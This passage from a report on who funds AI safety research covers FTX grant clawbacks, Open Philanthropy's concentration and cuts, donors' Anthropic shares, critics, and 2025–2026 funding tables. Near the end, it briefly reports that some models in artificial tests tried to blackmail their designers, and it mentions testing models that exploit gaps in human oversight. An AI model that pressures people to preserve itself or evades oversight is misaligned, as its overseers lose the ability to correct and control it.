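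The law on "fraudulent transfers" put the older grants at risk, and it can apply even when the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can reclaim a payment if the company received less than fair value for it while insolvent, meaning it owed more than it owned. Donors usually get nothing of commercial value for a gift, so the main dispute is over solvency. Federal law covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often cover four. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within both periods. The estate's lawyers argued in a later suit against Binance that FTX had certainly been insolvent by early 2021.

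Grantees could still face claims for money they had already spent. A nonprofit that received $1 million in April and spent it all on salaries by October could still owe $1 million, which it would have to take from its reserves or raise from another donor. The estate could sometimes pursue money that a grantee had passed on to someone else, although a second recipient who had given something of value in good faith had a stronger defence.

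The estate had two years from the filing, until November 2024, to sue. To preserve a claim past that date, it had to file a lawsuit or obtain a written agreement to suspend the time limit. A letter demanding repayment was not enough.

The estate's new managers, led by chief executive John J. Ray, soon began asking for donations back. According to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023), the gifts were hard to add up because they had passed through so many sources and agreements. In early February 2023 the estate asked recipients of FTX payments to return them by the end of the month. The notice did not directly mention the Future Fund, and none of the fund's grantees had yet received a formal demand.

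### What grantees gave back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside but reserved the right to change its mind if customers unexpectedly got their money back. Early in 2024, the estate told the court that it hoped to pay customers in full, but ARC still returned the grant that year, minus legal and administrative expenses.

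ARC acknowledged that its choice was easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million over two years for ARC, the same amount as the FTX grant. The matching sum suggests that it replaced the FTX money, although Open Philanthropy described it as general support. Christiano had been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so ARC had better access to a second funder than most grantees.

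Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, paid back far more. It was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and, at the time, Longview Philanthropy. Late in 2023 Habryka pointed out a court motion in which the American charity agreed to pay the estate $22.5 million, all the FTX money it had received in 2022. The two charities together paid $26,786,503. They kept some gifts from 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total. The estate would have found it harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent then, and the 2019 gifts were too small to justify a lawsuit.

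Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost of the settlements. A representative of Effective Ventures replied that it had already secured the money and would not use new donations or its projects' budgets. Part of the money had come from FTX, and the rest came from donors who gave it for this purpose. If Habryka was right, Moskovitz and Tuna were in effect repaying the creditors of FTX, the field's other large donor.

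In 2022 the New Venture Fund, an American charity, gave GiveWell $1.5 million that had come from FTX, and GiveWell sent the money to its recommended charities that May. FTX's bankruptcy estate later proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities from claims on their share.

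Universities also returned money. Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, reported that the University of Toronto would give back a research grant of nearly $500,000. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford would return all its FTX gifts, which the estate's lawyers put at about $5.5 million. Stanford said the gifts had largely paid for pandemic research. The lawyers gave the figure in a suit against Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school, so the university had strong reasons to settle the matter quickly.

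#### A grantee that had spent the money

Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million from FTX and, by the time of the collapse, had spent almost all of it on shared offices, LessWrong and a forum for alignment research. Its legal parent was the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Court papers list payments to the parent on six dates between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Three of the six fell within the 90-day period, so this one grantee would have needed to defend itself under both sets of rules.

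Lightcone says it offered the estate around $700,000, a large part of its assets and cash. The estate's lawyers rejected the offer without a counteroffer and took the matter to court. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and remained in the red until about the third quarter. It asked its two biggest funders for help repaying the creditors. Open Philanthropy refused to pay for a settlement, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

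ARC and Lightcone took opposite paths mainly because they had different amounts of FTX money left when FTX failed. A nonprofit that had spent its grant promptly, as its donor wanted, was in a worse position than one that had been slow to spend. No grantee had a reason to be that cautious in the summer of 2022.

#### The Center for AI Safety and the smaller grants

In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena requiring the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, to hand over details of payments and contracts. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX had sent the group at least $6.5 million in 2022. The request shows that the estate was considering a claim, but not that the group owed or repaid the money.

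An examiner the court appointed in March 2024 gave the best overview of the FTX estate's effort to recover donations. The estate's lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to trial, an average of no more than about $1.4 million each. If that total includes Effective Ventures' payments, they made up 38% of it.

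The FTX estate's lawyers decided that the smallest grants would cost more to recover than they were worth. Junior lawyers charged the estate about $1,000 an hour, so a week of one lawyer's work could cost up to $40,000. But many people with grants below $50,000 still received demand letters, because a letter costs much less than a lawsuit. They could not know whether the estate would sue, and some hired their own bankruptcy lawyers.

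#### The November 2024 deadline

In October 2024 the court approved the plan for paying FTX's creditors. Under the plan, FTX would repay 98% of customers, those with $50,000 or less on the exchange, within 60 days of the plan taking effect (Claims Journal, *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK*, 2024). One bankruptcy lawyer had suggested that clawbacks might disappear if customers got everything back. But FTX's assets had grown since it made the gifts, so its later ability to pay did not prove that it had been solvent at the time. Legal Dive noted in 2023 that the estate might profit greatly from FTX's shares in Anthropic.

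The estate was still filing suits in November 2024. White counts more than thirty in a few days that month, against exchanges, former business partners, political committees and nonprofits. The nonprofits included large political groups such as One Nation, a conservative organisation that had received $15.5 million.

After the deadline, an American grantee was safe if the estate had not sued it and it had not agreed to suspend the time limit. Most people with small grants fell into this group. The deadline did not end suits already in court, undo settlements, or necessarily protect grantees abroad. One recipient in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit under local law to expire, though he thought the estate was unlikely to hire lawyers there over a small grant.

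The outcome favoured recipients whom the estate had not pursued. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, while someone who had ignored a letter about a small grant could keep all of it. Some recipients did not want to keep the money, and after the time limit passed, one former grantee donated his whole grant to charities working on global poverty and health.

### How much other funders replaced

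Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its catastrophic-risk programmes in November 2022 while it reassessed. It then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. They could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if they wanted to set aside the money they had received for creditors. The short form asked mainly for the applicant's existing Future Fund proposal. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, and asked donors who could give more than $250,000 to get in touch.

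Open Philanthropy planned to judge the applications by the same standard as its other grants, with some allowance for the value of stability, and did not promise to honour FTX's commitments. It expected its standard to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. SFF's speculators could also make fast grants, but they had no duty to former FTX grantees either.

Only part of the resulting money is easy to identify, because Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations among its ordinary grants. It reports $753,162 in career-transition funding for individuals who had lost Future Fund money, a figure last updated in March 2024. Adding the $1.25 million for ARC brings the probable replacement funding to about $2.0 million.

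The Future Fund had promised about $32 million for AI safety by August 2022, but no one has published how much of it the fund paid or how much grantees later returned. The $2.0 million in identified replacement funding would have covered about 13% of the loss if half the promised money was lost, or 25% if a quarter was lost. These percentages leave out Open Philanthropy's other grants to affected organisations, which were probably larger than its grants to individuals, but some of the $753,162 went to people outside AI safety. Full replacement is unlikely, given Open Philanthropy's warning about rejections. At a rough guess, other funders replaced between a quarter and a half of the AI safety money that grantees lost.

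Other funders replaced much less of what the Future Fund might have given later. The fund committed its $32 million in about five months, a rate of $77 million a year. SFF's total rose by $24.2 million between 2022 and 2023. Even if that entire increase went to AI safety in response to the collapse, it would have replaced less than a third of the Future Fund's yearly rate. That rate may overstate what the fund would have given, since it began with a burst of grants and might have slowed down. Much of the money belonged to FTX's customers, so the field never had a legitimate claim to it.

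### Which damage another donor could have softened

The collapse cost grantees their expected income, exposed them to legal claims, damaged their reputations and left them with a stricter main funder. Another donor as large as Moskovitz could have greatly reduced some of these problems but done almost nothing about others.

A new donor would have helped most by replacing lost income. ARC had one willing funder when it needed to replace its grant, while the Cambridge student apparently had none in time. But the new donor could have helped only if their own wealth had held up in 2022. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost more than half their value that year, and ether lost about two-thirds, so the fortunes behind Open Philanthropy and SFF shrank just as FTX's disappeared. A donor whose money came from property or government bonds would therefore have helped the field more than another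 equally wealthy technology investor.

Legal claims against grantees were harder to offset after the collapse. Another donor could pay for settlements, as one did for Effective Ventures, but that money would go to FTX's creditors instead of new research. Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to guarantee them against clawbacks, but it declined. One argument against a guarantee was that an estate has more to gain from suing a student with no savings if a billionaire's foundation has promised to pay.

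Having more donors before the collapse would have limited both the income grantees lost and the clawback claims they could face. If FTX had supplied 80% of a nonprofit's $2 million budget, the nonprofit would have lost $1.6 million of income and could have faced a claim for another $1.6 million. If FTX had supplied 20%, each figure would have been $400,000.

The collapse would have hurt grantees' reputations no matter how many other donors they had, because they had accepted, and some had celebrated, money that turned out to be stolen. An independent investigation found no evidence that staff or leaders at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the charity still had to overhaul its procedures. It decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, which would also keep a claim against one project from endangering the others.

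More donors might have made it easier to voice doubts about Bankman-Fried. In the discussion under Beckstead and colleagues' letter, former Alameda staff described a mass departure in 2018 over his risk-taking and poor control of money, though they disagreed about the details. The head of Lightcone wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, and that they seemed to fear retaliation if he named them. He had expected dishonesty but not fraud on this scale. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that the split at Alameda had been bitter.

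Grantees could be reluctant to criticise someone who might pay them, and having a second funder makes criticism less risky. But Lightcone could already have gone to Open Philanthropy or SFF, and its head still shared his doubts mostly in private. Some commenters proposed that grantees state their reservations publicly when they accept money, so that taking a grant would not look like an endorsement. One pointed out that MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder ever, without apparent harm to its chances of further grants. This is encouraging evidence about Open Philanthropy, but the people who had worked for Bankman-Fried feared him in particular.

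Open Philanthropy's stricter standard also affected groups that FTX had never funded. For example, if ten projects cost $10 million each, two funders with $50 million each can together pay for all ten. If one funder disappears, the other can support only five, and it should now choose the best five of the ten. A project it had supported for years may lose its place to a better one that used to rely on the lost funder. Another large donor with money to spare could have kept both projects going.

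Lightcone's head had taken FTX's money partly because he thought it would leave Open Philanthropy and other funders with more to spend on better projects, and give Lightcone more freedom to pursue its own aims. He avoided FTX for a property loan because he did not want a long-term tie to it. After November 2022, Lightcone's two main funders were the two it had tried to rely on less.

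## What one dominant funder left out, and its ties to AI companies, 2023 to 2025

Good Ventures never came close to bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy kept paying its grantees after FTX failed. But depending on Open Philanthropy had drawbacks. A line of research could be delayed because Open Philanthropy had not found someone to run it, and a project could lose its funding because Moskovitz did not want to be responsible for it. Groups that studied or criticised AI companies also relied on donors who owned shares in an AI company.

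### A late start on technical safety

In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that the organization had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and that this was "too slow". The technical team had spent about $25 million on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. If the $50 million includes that sum, only about $25 million went to everything else, such as work on understanding how models reach their answers.

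Berger blamed the delay partly on hiring. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with long experience in the subject, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late in the year. Because Open Philanthropy was the biggest source of money, its failed search delayed more of the field's funding than it would have in a field with several large funders.

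He also said that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with its earlier technical grants and had not adjusted quickly enough as AI improved. This is the more forgivable mistake, because early safety researchers had to reason about systems that did not yet exist and could only be expected to produce modest results. By 2024, models were capable enough for researchers to test some of the predicted dangers directly, such as a model exploiting gaps in human oversight. The old grants were therefore a poor guide to what new ones could achieve, and a second large funder might have noticed this sooner.

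Staffing better explains the gap in information security, which includes preventing the theft of a company's most powerful models. Open Philanthropy recognised early that information security mattered, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) was already paying for some technical work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) says that staff were glad AISTOF had been there before they caught up. The fund gave some researchers another place to apply, but it was too small to fill the gap. Manifund estimates AISTOF's total giving at $47 million, less than Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2024 alone.

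Open Philanthropy began to catch up when it issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months, or about $8 million a month, nearly twice the 2024 rate. Applicants started with a statement of only 300 words. Had Open Philanthropy spent at that pace throughout 2024, it would have committed about $46 million more than it did. This is a rough upper estimate of how much funding the delay held back, because there may not have been enough good projects to absorb the money. Berger said it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

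### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin", since each new one took up its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and admitted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities.

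The sums were modest for the donors. Forbes India reports that the couple gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 financial year, 5% of which is $30 million. But a few million dollars could be most of the income of a small field with one main backer.

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), an online appeal to affected groups, pointed out that neither organisation had published a list of what it had dropped. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) named one subject that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures would not fund, which was research on "digital minds", or whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. A commenter on his post added work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp. Some groups linked to the rationality community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts and the LessWrong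 forum, also lost support.

#### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions in the same discussion. Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, guessed that the couple were dropping subjects that might harm their reputation or were "weird" in ways that caused them other problems. Moskovitz at first agreed, but later took this back because readers thought he meant only bad publicity.

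He also explained that a grant requires more from a donor than money. Somebody has to understand it, defend it and put up with the anger it causes, and he considered energy, attention and political influence "more finite than capital". He was willing to take this on when he believed strongly in the work, as with his political giving, which made him anxious about retribution. He was less willing to do it for insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without being convinced that it should take priority over chickens, cows or pigs. He said the cuts fell mainly where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high.

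Moskovitz also objected that digital minds research would encourage people to believe that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. Habryka replied that a movement trying to control new minds ought to ask whether those minds matter morally. Moskovitz did not dispute that, but he wanted another donor to pay for the research and do the explaining.

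One reader suggested that Moskovitz give an independent body a large sum and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him. A public correction made little difference. This limits regranting in practice, since donors may still be blamed for decisions they hand over.

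#### How the cuts affected staff

The cuts also changed what officers could propose. Berger told readers that staff would now have to meet a higher standard when recommending grants that took up the donors' limited attention, so the donors would rarely have to refuse a grant to influence what was funded.

In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast interview, Habryka claimed the problem was wider. He said that from mid-2023 or early 2024 a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy staff talked to Good Ventures too little to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the interview was one-sided, and Habryka had lost funding himself. But Moskovitz agreed in the online discussion that his decisions seemed to have had a "chilling effect". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. He also wrote that he did not trust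 Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it on these grants, because he had disagreed with too many outcomes.

#### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone had already lost part of its support. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of its work. That work included Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had designed to let donors besides Tallinn give money away.

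According to Habryka, quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone after June 2024. Habryka said the ban covered projects that did almost any rationality community building, even if there was a strong separate case for them.

Lightcone asked the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Habryka warned that with less than $2 million it would probably have to close or make very deep cuts. When the campaign ended in January 2025, it had raised just over $2.1 million, and he expected another $100,000 to $200,000. Open Philanthropy had been paying an average of $1.5 million a year, about half the target, so its departure accounts for much but not all of the shortfall. Lightcone had also lost its FTX money.

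It survived, and SFF recommended at least $1.27 million for it in 2025. A later appeal on Lightcone Infrastructure's donation site had raised $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal by June 2026. Like MIRI a decade earlier, it had readers who valued its work and could pay for it. A researcher on digital minds would have found it much harder to raise $2 million from the public.

Habryka thinks the dropped projects were central to the community that attracted Tallinn, McCaleb and other donors. Moskovitz objected that rationalists made room for people whose views he found offensive, and he did not want to discover that he had paid for their platform. Lightcone could be valuable to the field and still cause its backers a lot of trouble. A donor is entitled to weigh that trouble, but when one donor provides most of the funding, his tolerance for it limits what the field can do. Moskovitz still planned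 to give through Habryka's Lightcone Commons in 2026.

Good Ventures has reversed part of the policy too. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was again open to funding digital minds research and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre groups working on AI policy. Digital minds researchers had been excluded for about 15 months.

#### Conservative policy groups

Even if Good Ventures were willing to fund conservative groups, its support would be awkward for them. Moskovitz is a major donor to the Democrats, and a Republican staff member who learns that he pays for a think tank's work may discount its recommendations. Coefficient wrote in an October 2025 article that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in areas such as delivering medicine. A right-of-centre group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and a group working in Brussels benefits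 from identifiably European ones.

This obstacle became more serious after January 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Open Philanthropy still advises other donors about such groups, but those donors have to provide the money, and for most of the field's history there were very few of them.

### Shares in Anthropic

The $30 million grant to OpenAI had already raised the question of how close a safety funder should be to an AI company. The question was sharper with Anthropic because the donors owned shares. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which brought in $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested $500 million the following year. In 2024, its bankruptcy estate raised $884 million from a sale of Anthropic shares to help repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

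The two donors' money funded organisations that test Anthropic's models, compare them with its rivals' and propose laws that would bind the whole industry. An Anthropic shareholder gains if research makes the company look responsible and loses if a law slows it down, but could also gain from strict rules if they hurt a careless rival more. So even if the shares influenced the grants, it would be hard to tell in which direction.

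In mid-November 2025, Forbes India put Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic at $500 million, ten times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety in 2024. The couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025. Tuna said that any large return would go back into philanthropy and that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI.

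The transfer removes the chance of personal profit, but that was probably a small part of the problem. The couple have about $11 billion of their own and another $10 billion in Good Ventures. The stake was worth about 2% of that total, and they intend to give nearly all of it away. They still have a philanthropic interest in Anthropic's success, because the better the company does, the more money the vehicle will have for causes they care about. The transfer also came about four years after the investment, and until then grantees worked with a funder whose main donor held the shares personally.

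Tallinn has not moved his shares in this way, as far as is publicly known, but he has defended buying them. He argues that Anthropic's founders could have raised the same money from ordinary investors, that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the field needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. In that case the shares act as a kind of insurance, since they should be worth most when the danger is greatest. He admits that the money may come too late. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and if powerful AI arrived within a year or two, he might not be able to turn them into grants in time.

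Critics mostly accept that Anthropic would have found other investors, but they object that an investment by a well-known safety donor is an endorsement, which may have helped the company recruit staff and may make the donor slower to criticise it in public. Tallinn conceded that "aligned" investors might have helped with early recruiting, though he wasn't sure. Before investing, he had hesitated over the risk of signalling approval and had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. One critic proposed that he publish his concerns about a company before buying into it, so that engineers considering jobs there could read them. That would be easy for him and would address much of the complaint.

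Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He had left OpenAI's board in 2021. One critic of the investments says Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to make his investment. Carlsmith, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also left for Anthropic in 2025.

Karnofsky could no longer choose grants after he left Open Philanthropy, so the concern is more about the people who remained than about what he might do at Anthropic. Program officers may find it harder to back work that embarrasses a former boss's employer, or may hope for a job there. In its article, however, Open Philanthropy counts training programmes with alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among its successes, because it wants people who worry about the risks to work where the systems are built. MATS, one of those programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni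 work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies.

Both views are reasonable, and outsiders have little evidence to decide between them. Critics point to the incentives the shares create rather than to any particular grant the shares are known to have changed. Publishing staff members' ties to grantees would have made such a grant easier to find or rule out, but Open Philanthropy has not done so by default since 2017.

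### Critics outside the field

In October 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described a network of AI advisers in Washington whose salaries Open Philanthropy helped pay. Many were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. They also suspected that the rules the network favoured, such as licences for the most advanced systems, would protect leading companies that had ties to the funder.

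In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND, a large research organisation, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the Georgetown centre's first director.

Outside organizations have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and fellows work for the offices that host them. But scientific societies send fellows from dozens of disciplines with no common position, while Open Philanthropy had a definite view of which AI risks mattered most. Officials could have rejected that view, but they could judge it better if they knew that the fellow, the think tank and the outside expert they consulted all had the same funder.

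*Cari Tuna*, a short magazine profile, likewise notes that the grants have drawn scrutiny for concentrating on extreme dangers, such as AI helping terrorists. Tuna answers worries about regulation by comparing AI to nuclear power. She told Forbes India that early accidents led America to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left room for growth. This is an argument that safety rules help the technology in the long run, but it does not show which rules are worth having, or why one donor's grantees should have so large a part in writing them.

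Shazeda Ahmed and four other academics made a different criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They asked how people in the field come to believe what they do, and examined online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities support one another: forums recruit people, forecasts present the problem as urgent, and prizes and research positions reward those who work on it in the expected way. Members then take the same ideas into companies, universities and policy groups.

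The study's method suits the question of how ideas circulate. It is weaker evidence that the ideas are wrong, since any young field will have its own meeting places, prizes and shared assumptions, and a study of one field cannot show that it is unusually closed. The funding does strengthen the study's argument. Open Philanthropy had paid for LessWrong and for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and its own staff wrote some of the best-known forecasts. A person could therefore find the field, become convinced and get a job in it entirely through work that one donor had funded.

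The best reply is that people outside that circle have used the work. Government AI institutes have adopted Cybench and LAB-Bench, two tests that Open Philanthropy funded, to check whether new models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. This evidence is not wholly independent, because the UK institute employs people who took courses that Open Philanthropy paid for. The risks have also become less speculative. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk for biological and chemical misuse in 2025, and in artificial tests some models have tried to blackmail their designers. These findings are reason to take the risks seriously, but they don't settle how officials should divide their time between such risks and the harms people already suffer.

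In his review of 2024, Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overreached. He had not foreseen the better-organised lobby against AI regulation, and he noted that an early version of a Californian AI bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents. He also thought that the opposition of open-source advocates had been damaging and perhaps avoidable. With more kinds of funder, the field might have included people who saw that reaction coming.

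### The case for more funders

Open Philanthropy's leaders agreed that the field relied too heavily on it. When he announced the 2024 cuts, Berger called reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped create that risk. He said its staff had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and had refused to pay for Lightspeed's development. Another participant replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for tools that distributed his money. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time. He had thought the donor base was widening when FTX appeared, and became "quite fixated" on the subject again after FTX failed.

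The October 2025 article turned this regret into an argument aimed at new donors. It claimed that Open Philanthropy could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable grants Good Ventures was willing to make. At the midpoint of that range, $1 million from a new donor would do as much good as another $3.5 million from Good Ventures.

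New donors have an advantage partly because Good Ventures won't fund some projects. For example, a new donor can fund an excellent conservative policy group that no one else is funding. The field's small size also contributes. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. With climate giving at $9–15 billion, that implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which must include far more than technical research.

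#### How one dollar becomes two

Many of Open Philanthropy's main grantees want less than half their money to come from Good Ventures, so that they don't depend too much on one source. Suppose a group could use $2 million, Good Ventures would happily pay most of it, and other donors give $600,000. To stay at its limit, the group can accept only about $600,000 from Good Ventures, for a total of $1.2 million. If a new donor gives $100,000, the group can accept another $100,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget grows by $200,000.

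If a group caps one funder's share of its budget at *s*, each dollar from other donors makes room for up to *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) dollars from that funder. That is $0.50 with a cap of one third, $1 with a cap of 50%, and $1.50 with a cap of 60%. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage outside donations.

Doubling the money does not double the good it does, because Good Ventures' extra dollar would otherwise have gone to something else. Count a dollar of its marginal AI safety funding as worth 1, and a dollar to the capped group as worth *v*. The new donor's dollar adds *v*. The dollar it unlocks also adds *v* but takes 1 away from the marginal grant, so the total is:

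*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

| Value of a dollar to the group (*v*) | Value of a new donor's dollar, with the implicit match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' last grant, the match is worth nothing. For the match alone to produce the claimed range of 2 to 5, the group must be 1.5 to 3 times as good as that grant. This seems plausible for a strong group that has to turn money away. But Open Philanthropy published no calculation behind its range, and it had a reason to be optimistic because it was asking donors to use its advice.

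The match also requires that the limit is holding the group back. A group with plenty of other donors can already take all that Good Ventures wants to give, so a new donor doesn't increase that amount. The limit protects a group if its largest funder leaves, but it also makes losing any other donor more damaging. If a donor who gives $100,000 leaves, a group that keeps to its limit must also give up $100,000 from Good Ventures, and loses $200,000 in all.

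#### Whose advice the new donors would take

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant sums to AI safety, and it invited anyone with at least $250,000 a year to give to join them. In 2024 it typically sought donors with $1 million or more. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year, across all its causes.

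Habryka doubted such donors would get independent advice. He expected staff to keep Moskovitz's preferences in mind even when spending someone else's money, and thought a new donor with $200 million or more would do better to hire some of the staff away and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped other donors would make Open Philanthropy less dependent on him. He offered to leave its board, and said his apparent power came from the lack of other money rather than from any formal control.

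New donors who follow Open Philanthropy's advice can pay for what Moskovitz declines, give a policy group a more suitable backer and make room under a funding cap. They are much less likely to correct the staff's mistakes. An adviser can't recommend a project it has overlooked, and in 2023 and 2024 a donor who relied on Open Philanthropy would probably have been as late to technical safety as it was. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this limitation in its article by welcoming AISTOF and Longview as separate sources of advice.

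## Who funds AI safety in 2026 and where the money comes from

Funders of AI safety work outside AI companies expect to more than triple their giving from 2025 to 2026. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna still supply most of the money. Much larger sums may later come from Anthropic's founders and staff and from the foundation that owns part of OpenAI.

### Money given in 2025 and expected in 2026

The table lists the main funders' AI safety giving in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures date from the summer, and most are outsiders' estimates.

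| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Twice its first-half total |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from $130 million of grants so far |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of its plan |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Expected size of the first round |
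| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 10 | 10 | $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Twice its first-half total |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Its plan to give ten times its first $400,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | Guess, as the fund no longer reports its grants regularly |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |

Newer figures lower two of these entries. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The $400 million estimate for 2025 was probably higher because it included a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Manifund's November bulletin puts Longview's expected 2026 giving at $200 million, down from an earlier estimate of $350 million,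 which assumed that Longview would give as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share, table above | 72% | 56% |
| Largest funder's share, newer figures | 70% | 61% |
| Effective number of funders, table above | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Effective number of funders, newer figures | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The effective number equals the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared amounts. For 2026, the newer figures give:

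1,643² ÷ 1,114,361 ≈ 2.4

Funding has become a little less concentrated, but only because of one newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, the effective number for 2026 would be 1.8 on the newer figures, lower than in 2025. The foundation's $250 million is also among the least certain entries. If Coefficient commits $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion, the effective number falls to 2.2 even with the foundation included.

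Moskovitz and Tallinn appear in more than one row because both give through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Grouping that money by donor lowers the 2026 figure from 2.4 to about 2.3. The table excludes the Astralis Foundation, the GTR AI Safety Fund and the Transformative AI Fund, so it makes funding look somewhat more concentrated than it is.

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the year's growth. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had not been sure of such a rise, and Coefficient warned in the March letter that its AI grants might not grow dramatically in 2026 because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use more money later. Its spending on technical safety had already risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according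 to the same letter.

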